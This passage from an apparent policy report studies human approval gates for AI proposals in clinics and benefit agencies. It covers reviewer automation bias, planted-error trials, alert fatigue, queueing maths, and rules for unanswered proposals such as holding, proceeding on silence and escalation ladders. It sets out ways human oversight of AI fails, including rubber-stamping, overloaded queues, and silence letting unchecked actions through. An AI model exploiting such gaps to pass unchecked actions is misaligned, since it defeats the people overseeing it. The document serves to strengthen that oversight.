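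Other research supports this explanation. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check. Earlier studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) linked time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on decision software. Sánchez suggests that difficulty of checking may also explain why AI support has improved cancer screening, where a doctor can inspect the marked spot, but did not clearly help in a trial of open-ended diagnosis. Nobody has directly tested Sánchez's suggestion.

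The question reviewers are asked may also affect how often they catch a wrong proposal. The Imperial researchers asked explicitly whether each recommendation should be stopped. The physicians with the message drafts had a reply ready and a queue to clear, so sending it was the natural next step. An approval screen can ask explicitly whether to stop an action, or it can present the action ready to approve, with others waiting.

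A clinic should therefore not expect its physicians to catch every kind of error at the same rate. They would probably notice a proposal for 200 mg of lisinopril instead of 20 mg. They would be more likely to miss that the AI system had overlooked a note about dizziness, unless the gate software showed that note on the approval screen.

In all four experiments, at least a fifth of the advice in the group exposed to errors was wrong. A reviewer in a real clinic may see a hundred good proposals between two bad ones, so her attention may weaken. But she also knows that a real patient will take the drug, which may make her more careful. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

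### What physicians changed when they oversaw g-AMIE

A reviewer can also make a good proposal worse. Simulated cases with Google's g-AMIE, the system that interviews patients and leaves the diagnosis for a physician to authorise, give some evidence of how often this happens. The reviewing physicians accepted 93.3% of its draft messages to patients, with or without edits. Vedadi and colleagues then asked independent physicians to rate the notes before and after editing.

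The edits improved the diagnosis in only about four of the 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. They had less effect on treatment plans. The raters approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of the cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought she had not edited the notes appropriately.

These ratings may be too harsh on the reviewers. Some edited for reasons other than diagnostic accuracy, such as making a note suitable for billing or easier for a patient to understand. They also could not question the patient themselves, and several wanted to. From reading the edits, the researchers concluded that the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. The study had no planted errors, so it does not measure how often reviewers catch them, but it gives reason not to assume that a physician's edit is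 an improvement.

Physicians took about 60% as long to review a g-AMIE case as physicians in an earlier study had taken to complete a full consultation by text. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, report that g-AMIE's long-winded notes lengthened the reviews and that physicians found the work mentally demanding.

Physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would spend writing the replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, and compared AI drafts with the real replies. The difference from g-AMIE is probably how much work the AI system takes over. g-AMIE interviews the patient, a long task that the physician does not have to repeat. A drafted reply saves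 her only the typing, and she still has to read the patient's message, check the record and decide what to advise.

A designer who plans for 30-second reviews should first time some careful reviews. If checking a proposal properly takes as long as doing the task without AI, the clinic will either save no time or, more likely, get hasty reviews.

### Caseworkers and stereotypes

Less evidence exists about officials who decide on benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*. In the first, 605 participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

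The researchers therefore found no automation bias, meaning extra deference to a machine, but this does not mean that participants were good at rejecting wrong predictions. Sánchez describes a similar result among physicians. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by about as much when they thought it came from an AI system as when they thought it came from a human expert.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

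The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. It found neither extra deference to the algorithm nor the selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

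For a benefit agency, selective deference would mean that caseworkers check the evidence carefully for some claimants but approve the same proposal for others with little checking. Caseworkers who catch 60% of wrong proposals on average could be catching 75% for one group of claimants and 45% for another. The agency would find this out only by calculating the rate separately for each group.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

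Results like these led the legal and policy scholar Ben Green (2021) to argue that requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, rules on government algorithms rely on effective human oversight when the evidence suggests that people often cannot provide it. The rules then create a false sense of security and let both agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the damage the software does. For example, an agency can defend a poor system by pointing out that a caseworker approves every decision.

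A gate could leave people worse off if it leads an agency to accept a less accurate system. To use invented figures, suppose an agency would normally reject any system that was wrong more than 5% of the time, but accepts one that is wrong 8% of the time because caseworkers will check its proposals. If they catch a third of the errors, about 53 wrong decisions per 1,000 still get through, compared with 50 from a system with a 5% error rate and no reviewer.

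Green proposes putting the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under these rules, before its system proposed ending anyone's award, the agency in the disability case would have to measure how often its reviewers catch wrong proposals and publish the result.

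People in real jobs do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child maltreatment hotline where staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each report. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The study predates Green's article and covers only one service, but it weakens any general claim that oversight cannot work.

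Others accept Green's diagnosis and would make the rules stricter. When the UK government was considering removing Article 22 from its data protection law, Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argued for keeping it and defining it properly, so that an official who rubber-stamps a computer's score would not count as human involvement. The draft UK guidance on meaningful involvement now takes much the same position.

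These responses are compatible with most of what Green proposes. A strict definition of approval specifies what an agency's caseworkers should do, and measuring the catch rate shows whether they succeed. Green's argument is strongest against an agency that has neither, but it is a weak argument for removing reviewers, since even a catch rate of one third would prevent about 17 of 50 wrongful terminations. The agency should set the AI system's maximum error rate as if no reviewer existed, and treat the errors reviewers catch as additional protection.

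### Judging before seeing the proposal

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI system's answer might reduce deference. All the Imperial doctors did this, which may partly explain their high catch rate, but no comparison group saw the recommendation first, so we can't tell how much it helped.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians do better consulting an AI system from the start or after answering on their own. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Some could use it from the start. The rest wrote down their own answers first, then saw the system's analysis and a comparison of the two. Those who used the system from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps,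 which matter most for treatment, those who started with the system scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

This counts against judging first if the goal is to get the most out of good advice. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI system alone scored slightly higher than either group, so deferring to it would raise a physician's score. The trial did not test what happens when the advice is wrong, which is the situation a gate exists for.

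In the trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. A physician who sees the system repeat her mistake may become more confident that she was right. A gate can avoid this because it stores a fixed copy of the proposal before the reviewer enters anything. The software only has to hide that copy until she has recorded her own judgment.

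Hiding the proposal is hard. If the caseworker receives files only when the AI system proposes ending an award, she knows what it proposes before she opens the man's file. The agency would have to mix in files where the system proposes no change. Reviewing the extra files takes more staff time, but the agency can also plant test cases in the mixed queue to measure directly how often caseworkers catch wrong proposals.

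Deciding first may also keep reviewers in practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI. After AI detection came into routine use, their rate in colonoscopies without it fell to 22.4%. The researchers compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the decline. If the loss of skill is real, a physician who spends years approving proposals may become worse at spotting a bad one.

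The evidence does not justify hiding every proposal. A clinic could hide proposals only for severe and hard-to-reverse actions, where a missed error would do the most damage, and for a small random sample of the rest. The order of review may also affect how a jury later judges a physician's mistake.

### Giving reasons for yes as well as no

Many systems ask clinicians for a reason only when they reject a suggestion, which makes rejecting more work than accepting. Sokol's September 2026 opinion article on professional ethics, which Sánchez cites, recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting an AI recommendation as well as rejecting one, and that they record the justification. Under its recommendation, the fact that the system produced the suggestion does not count as a justification.

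No trial discussed here tested this rule, and the best evidence for it is indirect. Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people relied less on automation when they were accountable to others for their decisions. Having to write a reason that a colleague may read creates some of this accountability.

A requirement to give a reason would achieve little if it were badly designed. If the physician can choose "clinically appropriate" from a menu, she will choose it every time, and if the AI system drafts the reason, she just has another text to approve. It would be better to ask for one fact that does not appear in the proposal. For example, the caseworker could name the page of the medical report that best supports ending the award and the page that best supports continuing it. She would have to open the report to do this, and a colleague could check her answer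 in a minute. Because this takes time, the agency should require it for terminations but not for address changes.

### Warnings, explanations and second opinions

Software can also direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful proposals. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Three of the suggestions contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each suggestion. The rating came with a red, amber or green light and was based on the average assessment of three other language models.

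Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial could not separate the effect of the general statement from that of the lights. Still, the cues are the best-supported remedy here, because they are the only one that researchers tested against planted errors with a comparison group.

The lights could also introduce new automation bias. In the UK regulator's recruitment example, a manager who saw candidates rated red, amber or green stopped looking properly at the red ones. A physician might likewise stop reading proposals with a green light. If the checking models share a weakness with the system that wrote the proposal, they may rate a wrong proposal green. A cautious clinic could show only warnings, so that the display never seems to endorse a proposal.

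Explanations of the AI system's reasoning have a weaker record, though developers often hope they will help reviewers spot faulty reasons. The Imperial doctors looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Because the same system writes both the proposal and the explanation, a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the proposal is right.

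The Imperial results also support giving reviewers an easy way to ask for help. Requests for a senior opinion raised the share of unsafe recommendations stopped or escalated from 83% to 92%. But doctors wanted a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. At those rates, 1,000 proposals with 50 unsafe would produce about 370 requests. Few clinics have enough senior physicians to answer them all, so a clinic might offer senior opinions mainly to junior staff or for the most serious proposals.

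### Sending reviewers fewer proposals

The longest experience of reviewer fatigue comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians in earlier studies overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Researchers call the underlying problem alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many.

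Doctors are right to dismiss the many alerts that are irrelevant, so an override rate alone does not prove fatigue. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of possible sepsis. An independent study covering 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of the model's alerts were false and that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who habitually ignored the alerts would usually have been right, but would also have ignored the 12% or so that were correct.

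Doctors who are tired of alerts dismiss them, but fatigue at an authorisation gate leads doctors to accept the software's proposals, because approving is the quickest way to empty the queue. A high override rate for alerts and a high approval rate for proposals can therefore both be signs that a reviewer has stopped reading them.

AI systems can easily produce more material than anyone needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never received a response, so staff had to look past many unneeded drafts. Improving the instructions to the AI system raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests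 that better drafts help but do not solve the problem of volume.

One reason to send reviewers fewer proposals is that they can spend longer on each. A physician with an hour a day for reviews can give 30 seconds to each of 120 proposals, or three minutes to each of 20. Three minutes is enough to read a potassium result and a recent note, which often can't be done in 30 seconds. None of the experiments described here varied the length of the queue and measured the catch rate, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

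A clinic can shorten the review queue without making patients less safe. It can stop the AI system from proposing changes too small to matter, combine related changes for one patient into a single proposal, and hold each proposal until the necessary test results arrive. Routine, low-risk dose changes can move to a standing protocol. If the queue is still too long for careful reading, the clinic should limit how many proposals each reviewer receives a day, and either hire more reviewers or enrol fewer patients.

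## Deciding what happens when nobody answers

Reviewers go on leave, fall ill and run out of time, so some proposals will reach their deadline without an answer. If the clinic or agency has not chosen a rule for these cases, the software will follow its default setting.

### The options at the deadline

Suppose the 67-year-old woman's physician has had two days to review the proposal to raise her amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg, and has not opened it. The clinic could have set its gate to respond in any of five ways.

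| Option | What happens to the woman | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | She stays on 5 mg | Her blood pressure stays high |
| Proceed | The pharmacy sends 10 mg | Nobody has checked the dose |
| Escalate | Another physician receives the proposal | He may not answer either, and knows her less well |
| Move to a safe interim state | She stays on 5 mg, measures her pressure daily, and a nurse rings her | It takes staff time and is safe only for a while |
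| Take a smaller reversible step | She takes 7.5 mg for a week under a standing protocol | No clinician has looked at her case |

Escalation only postpones the problem, because the last person on the list may also fail to answer. Every gate therefore needs a rule for what happens to the proposed action if nobody answers.

Designers of AI agents disagree about what should happen when nobody answers an approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions built into programs that turn a language model's replies into actions. An unanswered request can time out and count as denied, wait indefinitely, or wait indefinitely with one reminder. Joshi's own program never answers a request automatically, on the ground that a timeout "answers for the person". Four of the five other programs whose handling of this Joshi could observe waited indefinitely, although that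 count rests on Joshi's notes and recollection.

In a worked example in *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents in regulated work, the software treats a purchase order of €50,000 or more as denied if a manager doesn't respond within ten minutes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) lets each organisation choose whether to end the action or hold it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a system in which medium-risk actions go ahead after about 30 seconds unless somebody cancels them, while high-risk actions wait for approval. Thirty seconds may be enough for a user who is watching the agent work, but not for a caseworker with a queue of files.

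Waiting and denial both keep the action from happening, but they leave different records. If a benefit agency's software marks an unread application as denied, the applicant may receive a refusal that no caseworker made. The gate prevents this by recording unanswered requests separately as "expired".

### Comparing the two losses

Whether to hold or carry out an unanswered proposal depends on the chance *p* that it is wrong, the harm *H* of carrying it out if it is wrong, and the loss *B* from withholding it if it is right.

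If the software proceeds, it causes harm only when the proposal is wrong, so the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it holds, it causes a loss only when the proposal is right, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Holding is better when

**p × H > (1 − p) × B**

Dividing both sides by *p* × *B* shows how many times larger *H* has to be than *B*.

| Share of unanswered proposals that are wrong | Holding is better if H is more than |
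|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × B |
| 2% | 49 × B |
| 5% | 19 × B |
| 10% | 9 × B |
| 50% | B |

If 2% of the AI's proposals are wrong, holding every unanswered proposal withholds 49 right ones for each wrong one it stops. Holding is then justified only if the harm from the wrong one would outweigh the 49 small losses. More accurate AI systems weaken the case for holding but do not remove it, because losing a home can easily be more than 49 times as bad as waiting a few days for a decision.

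The inequality assumes that *H* and *B* can be measured on one scale, although comparing a broken hip with a stroke, or a lost home with overpaid public money, requires judgment that a formula can't provide. It also assumes that holding a wrong proposal or executing a right one causes no loss. Both *H* and *B* are averages, so a designer who especially wants to avoid rare deaths would give those deaths extra weight.

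*B* usually grows with each day of waiting, while *H* depends on how soon somebody would notice the mistake and how much of the damage they could still repair. The comparison can therefore favour holding the action for a week but not for a year.

The inequality also leaves out how the rule changes people's behaviour. A caseworker who knows that unread files will be resolved automatically has less reason to read them.

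### Why unanswered proposals may be worse than average

The AI system's overall error rate can be a poor estimate of *p*, because reviewers do not leave proposals unanswered at random. In the benefit example, 50 of the agency's 1,000 proposals to end awards are wrong. Suppose caseworkers answer 900 and put off the 100 with the longest and most confusing files. If those 100 contain 20 of the 50 errors, *p* is 20% among the unanswered proposals, and holding is better whenever *H* is more than four times *B*. Using the overall error rate of 5% would put that threshold at 19 times *B*.

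The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If caseworkers refuse obviously bad proposals at once and leave the routine ones for later, the remaining 100 might contain a single error. If proposals went unanswered because caseworkers were off sick, the error rate would be about the same as usual.

Sometimes the same fault leaves a proposal unanswered and makes it wrong. A network failure that keeps alerts from reaching the physician may also keep new laboratory results from reaching the AI system, which then bases its proposals on old data. The agency or clinic can estimate *p* properly by having someone later review a random sample of the proposals that nobody answered in time.

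### Raising a dose

For the woman's dose increase, medical trials give a rough idea of *B*. *Time to Clinical Benefit of Intensive Blood Pressure Lowering* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2022) combined six trials with 27,414 patients aged 60 or over. Treating to a lower blood pressure target took 9.1 months on average to prevent one heart attack, stroke or similar event per 500 patients, but harms such as fainting and falls can happen immediately.

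If that benefit built up evenly, a week's delay would lead to about one extra event per 20,000 patients. At a *p* of 2%, holding for a week is better if *H* is more than 49 times that, meaning that a wrong increase has more than about a 1 in 400 chance of causing an injury as serious as a heart attack or stroke. For a month's hold, the threshold is about 1 in 90.

These figures are approximate. The trials compared treatment targets over several years, not single dose changes. The true time to benefit could plausibly be from 4 to 21 months. If it is 4 months, delay would do more than twice as much harm.

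Long delays appear to matter. The review *What is the evidence base for diagnosing hypertension* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which delays of 1.4 months or more in intensifying treatment were associated with a 12% higher risk of an acute cardiovascular event or death. Some of that increase may be due to other differences between patients with long delays and the rest. The evidence supports delaying a dose increase for days or perhaps a few weeks, but not indefinitely.

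### Ending a benefit and granting one

If 5% of the agency's proposals to end an award are wrong, proceeding when nobody answers would do an average of £400 of harm per proposal, as calculated earlier. Suppose an award is worth £600 a month. Holding a proposal would then cost the agency an average of £570 a month, because 95% of the awards should have ended. By this measure, holding is better for about the first three weeks.

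Three weeks is better understood as a deadline for the agency's staff to read the file than as a reason to end the man's disability benefit on day 22 if nobody has read it. The £600 goes to the claimant, who may depend on it. The agency can also end its own loss at any time by reading the file, and the claimant cannot make it do so.

Now suppose the AI system proposes granting the benefit to a new claimant who has no other income. If a month without money does £1,000 of harm through rent arrears and borrowing, and a wrong grant costs the agency £600 a month, then at the same 5% error rate, holding the proposal for a month costs an average of £950 and proceeding costs £30. The agency should therefore pay her while it decides.

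It could do this with an interim payment that Parliament or the agency's rules authorise in advance. Proceeding with the full award would raise the legal problem discussed earlier, because a favourable decision based on health data is still a significant decision under UK law. The agency should also tell her whether it could ask for the money back, since an unexpected debt could harm her later.

If the AI system proposes refusing her application, blocking the refusal alone does not help her, because she has no existing payment to continue. The agency has to create a safe interim state, and an interim payment would again be enough.

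### An infusion that runs out

Some treatments stop unless somebody renews them. Suppose a patient in septic shock is receiving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure and wears off quickly, and the order expires at 14:00. An AI system proposes renewing the order at the same rate. If the intensive care doctor does not answer and the authorisation gate blocks the renewal, the patient stops receiving the drug.

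Even brief disturbances in the flow of norepinephrine can be dangerous. In *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*, Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015) followed 411 syringe changes in 50 patients. Blood pressure fell by a fifth or more after 12.4% of nurses' manual changes and 5.5% of automatic changes by a linked pair of pumps. The nurses had trained for the procedure and had a full syringe ready, so an empty syringe would presumably be much worse.

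If losing the drug is at least as harmful as continuing it wrongly, holding renewals when nobody answers would be better only if more than half of them were wrong. The hospital should therefore let the infusion continue at its current rate and require approval to change or stop it. That rate may become wrong as the patient's condition changes, so staff still have to monitor the patient and answer the alarm.

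The linked pumps also avoid depending on an answer at the critical moment. A nurse loads the second syringe and confirms the settings beforehand. When the first syringe is nearly empty, the pump switches by itself and sounds a buzzer to prompt the nurse to watch the patient's blood pressure.

Some devices set the rate themselves. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers systems that adjust such drugs in response to measured blood pressure. The guidance says these systems can give timely treatment and reduce workload, but lists flaws in the algorithm and automation bias among the hazards. It also defines a "fallback mode", which RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, describes as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. A hospital needs to choose a similar state for unanswered proposals,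 and for norepinephrine that state cannot be one in which the infusion stops.

The best rule in each of these cases protects the patient or claimant while nobody is reviewing the proposal. That means putting a termination on hold, but paying an applicant and continuing an infusion.

### Reasons to hold even when the numbers are close

Accountability matters as well as expected loss. If the woman, or anyone investigating later, asks why her dose doubled, a physician who approved it can give a reason. Under proceed on silence, the clinic could say only that the AI system proposed the dose and nobody objected. The person who chose that rule couldn't explain her dose either, because they never considered her case.

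Silence is also poor evidence of agreement, because a physician may not answer if she is ill, is overloaded or never received the alert. Carrying out the action anyway treats her as if she had agreed, so a valid approval needs an affirmative act.

The protection also disappears when people most need it. If a fault makes the AI system send ten times as many proposals as usual, reviewers will read a smaller share of them, and the rest will go ahead if silence counts as permission. Besanson argues that allowing actions whenever no operator is available makes escalation useless when the workload is high, which is the opposite of what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. The legal claim is open to question because Article 14 does not generally require approval in advance, but the practical one is sound.

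The rule also determines who bears the burden of a staff shortage. If the agency ends awards when no caseworker responds, it saves money by employing too few caseworkers, and some claimants wrongly lose their awards. If it keeps paying until a caseworker decides, each day of delay costs it another day's payment, which gives it a reason to hire. For new applications the incentive is reversed, because the agency saves money while applicants go without. This supports continuing existing awards until a caseworker decides, and making interim payments to new applicants while they wait.

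### Objections to holding

Holding an unanswered proposal can harm patients, and late treatment is already a problem in medicine. *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management* reports that inertia, the failure to step up treatment when a patient needs it, affected more than half of high-risk primary care patients with uncontrolled risk factors such as high blood pressure. Cholesterol improved less over 90 days in patients whose treatment stayed the same. *Cardiorenal Syndrome*, a review, lists safety worries and short consultations among the causes of inertia. Holding every unanswered proposal to increase treatment could make the problem worse.

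Long delays do harm patients, and *B* in the inequality represents that harm. But the harm is also a reason to have a second physician review the case on the third day, which avoids a long delay without giving the patient an unchecked dose. The evidence on inertia counts most against a clinic that holds proposals without trying to get them answered.

Another objection is that a hold becomes a refusal without reasons when an office doesn't have enough staff. An applicant whose grant is held for eight months receives no money or explanation, and may have no decision to appeal against. Some legal systems deal with this by treating an authority's silence as a decision that the applicant can challenge.

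An agency can answer this objection only by preventing the situation. It should set a deadline for each hold, tell the applicant when that deadline passes, and make a named manager responsible for the number of unanswered cases. Joshi suggests a further safeguard for AI agents: every refusal message should identify its source, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask. If an agency cannot do these things, the objection succeeds, and the agency should not use the AI system for applications.

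A more philosophical objection is that preferring to hold is merely omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from failing to act. A stroke on 5 mg is no better for the woman than an equally disabling fall on 10 mg, yet the clinic may feel less responsible for the stroke.

Two reasons to favour her present dose do not depend on this bias. A physician examined her and chose 5 mg, whereas nobody has approved 10 mg. The clinic can also raise the dose tomorrow, whereas it could not undo a fall caused by raising it today. Both reasons weaken with time, because the old prescription becomes less relevant to her condition and a stroke is irreversible too. Neither reason applies to the infusion, since the doctor who wrote an order ending at 14:00 probably did not intend the patient to go without the drug. It is therefore fair to criticise holding everything indefinitely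 as omission bias, but not holding a dose increase for a few days.

### How staffing determines how often silence occurs

The number of reviewers often matters more than the rule, because it determines how often the rule applies. Suppose that one physician reviews proposals, taking four minutes on average, so she can finish 15 an hour. If proposals arrive at random, the standard formula for a queue with a single server gives the share that are still unfinished after a time *t*:

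**share unfinished = e^(−(μ − λ) × t)**

Here *μ* is the number she can finish per hour, *λ* is the number that arrive per hour, *t* is the time in hours and *e* is about 2.718. With 12 arrivals an hour, *μ* − *λ* is 3, and the share unfinished after one hour is *e*⁻³, or 5%.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time until she finishes a proposal | Unfinished after 60 minutes |
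|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 1% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 13 | 87% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows towards 100% |

When proposals increase from 12 to 14 an hour, the share she doesn't answer in time rises from 5% to 37%, even though she can handle 15 an hour on average. Proposals arrive in bunches, and at 14 an hour she has spare capacity for only one more, so each backlog takes a long time to clear.

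Besanson compares the average wait with the time available for a decision. With 12 proposals arriving each hour, the average wait is 20 minutes, well within a one-hour limit, but one proposal in 20 still waits longer than an hour. The clinic should also limit the share of proposals that miss the deadline.

The formula assumes that arrivals are independent, that the physician takes proposals in order without breaks, and that review times follow a particular distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the wait grows with both the average review time and how much review times vary. At 12 arrivals an hour, the table's assumptions give an average wait of 16 minutes before the physician starts on a proposal. If nine proposals in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 22, the average review would still take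 4 minutes, but the average wait would rise to 26 minutes.

The 37% also assumes that late proposals stay in her queue. If the gate removes any proposal she has not started within an hour, the queue shortens for the rest, and only about 3% reach the limit at 14 arrivals an hour. A short queue therefore does not prove good staffing. At 20 arrivals an hour, she could read at most three quarters of the proposals, and under proceed on silence the software would carry out the others unread, which would keep her queue manageable.

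Adding a second reviewer can cut waiting time by much more than half. At 14 arrivals an hour, a proposal waits 56 minutes on average for a single physician to start on it, but only about one minute if two physicians share the queue. The second physician would be idle for much of the day, which a manager may see as waste, but this spare time keeps the waits short.

For the same reason, a short absence can create a backlog that takes hours to clear. If a single physician who can review 15 proposals an hour takes an hour for lunch when 12 arrive an hour, she returns to a backlog of 12. She reduces it by three an hour, so she needs four hours to catch up. At 14 arrivals an hour, she would need 14 hours.

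A long queue may also make the approvals worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer who wants to minimise total cost checks fewer AI outputs as the queue grows, because time spent on one case delays all the others. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model, assumes that human reviewers are always accurate and leaves falling accuracy under a backlog to future research. A clinic should assume that on busy days its physicians approve some proposals without properly checking them.

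Hiring may not keep up with demand, because it raises review capacity linearly at best, while the work to be reviewed can grow at a compound rate (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). A clinic can also stop the AI system from making non-urgent proposals once the queue reaches a set length, or enrol fewer patients.

### Setting the deadline

The designer should base each deadline on the patient's or claimant's situation, and the clinic or agency should then find the staff to meet it. The designer takes the latest time at which waiting is still safe and subtracts the time needed to carry out the action and to reach each further reviewer.

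The norepinephrine trial shows how short this time can be. In the group with manual changes, the pump delivered 6 ml an hour at the median dose. Nurses changed the syringe when 5 ml or less remained, enough for at most 50 minutes, and an alarm sounded below 2 ml. If a request for a new order went out only with the alarm, staff would have 20 minutes at that rate to find a doctor, get an answer and prepare the drug, so the request should go out hours earlier.

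Besanson ties the deadline to a "reversibility window", the time before an action becomes harder to undo. That limit is useful for an action that has already happened, but the deadline for a proposal on hold depends on how long the patient can safely wait. The two periods can be very different. For example, a dose increase takes seconds to reverse in the record, but the patient can wait several days for it.

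For the same reason, one deadline will not suit every proposal. If the woman's blood pressure fell to 88/50 and she nearly fainted, the proposal to stop her amlodipine should reach someone within minutes. In a first-come, first-served queue, it would wait behind routine dose increases. The gate therefore needs at least one separate queue for urgent proposals, with its own reviewer on duty.

### An escalation ladder

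An escalation ladder lists who receives an unanswered proposal next, and when. The times here are examples, and a clinician or benefits specialist should set the real ones.

| Step | Raise amlodipine | Stop amlodipine after near-fainting | End a disability benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Her physician, for 2 working days | Her physician, for 10 minutes | Assigned caseworker, for 5 working days |
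| Reminder | After 1 day | After 5 minutes | After 3 working days |
| Second reviewer | A colleague, until day 4 | The duty doctor, for 10 minutes | Another caseworker, until day 10 |
| Last reviewer | The clinic's medical lead, until day 7 | The on-call doctor, for 10 minutes | Team manager, until day 15 |
| If nobody answers | She stays on 5 mg, the proposal expires, and a nurse books an appointment | A nurse rings her within the hour and follows a standing protocol | Payment continues and the proposal expires |

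The last row matters in urgent cases because it lets the nurse act even if three doctors fail to answer. A patient in immediate danger should go straight to the emergency path without waiting for the ladder.

Each reviewer on the ladder should receive the full case. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system in which groups of AI agents divide up work, has a useful pattern for this. If nobody answers in time, the question stays open, and the responsible agent's superior receives the original objective, the information requested, the name of the intended respondent and the available evidence. The software never records a missing answer as acceptance. The superior can ask for clarification, reassign the work or change an outdated request.

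AutoSwarm also checks beforehand that the recipient can answer without the result that the requester is waiting to produce. A clinic needs a similar check that the colleague is on duty, can access the woman's records, has authority to prescribe and is not waiting for the absent physician's opinion.

Some software designs allow escalation to another machine. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes suspending the action until a higher authority responds, but that authority may be a human, an AI agent with more permissions or an external workflow. At an authorisation gate, every escalation step must lead to a person, because otherwise software could approve a proposal just because no human had answered in time.

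An escalation ladder greatly reduces the number of unanswered proposals if its reviewers miss them for unrelated reasons. In that case, three reviewers who each answer 80% of proposals in time would leave only 0.8% unanswered. But reviewers are often unavailable at the same time. A public holiday, a flu outbreak or a failed paging system could stop all three from answering, so at least one step should use a different means of contact, such as a telephone call.

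Escalation also moves work to people who have other duties. If one physician receives 14 proposals an hour, escalating any she has not started within an hour would send a senior colleague about one every two hours. If she were absent, the colleague would receive all 14 an hour. Escalation is a safeguard for proposals that occasionally go unanswered, and the clinic still needs a replacement when someone is away.

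### Nights and weekends

AI systems keep making proposals when the clinic is closed. Joshi recommends that software first check whether anyone is available to answer. If nobody is, it should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and give the reason, because the request would otherwise wait forever. A clinic can adapt this by connecting the gate to the staff rota. At two in the morning, the gate should send an urgent proposal to the on-call doctor and hold a routine one until morning without starting its two-day deadline.

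Only deadlines for routine proposals should pause overnight. If the woman's blood pressure falls dangerously on a Friday evening, she could be harmed before Monday. The clinic should count nights and weekends towards urgent deadlines and arrange cover for those hours. Otherwise, it should tell patients clearly that nobody reads their measurements at night and whom to ring if they feel unwell.

The on-call doctor needs the same approval screen, records and authority as the daytime reviewer, not just a summary on her phone. The clinic should also send her few proposals, because a doctor who has been woken four times for minor changes may approve the fifth proposal without reading it.

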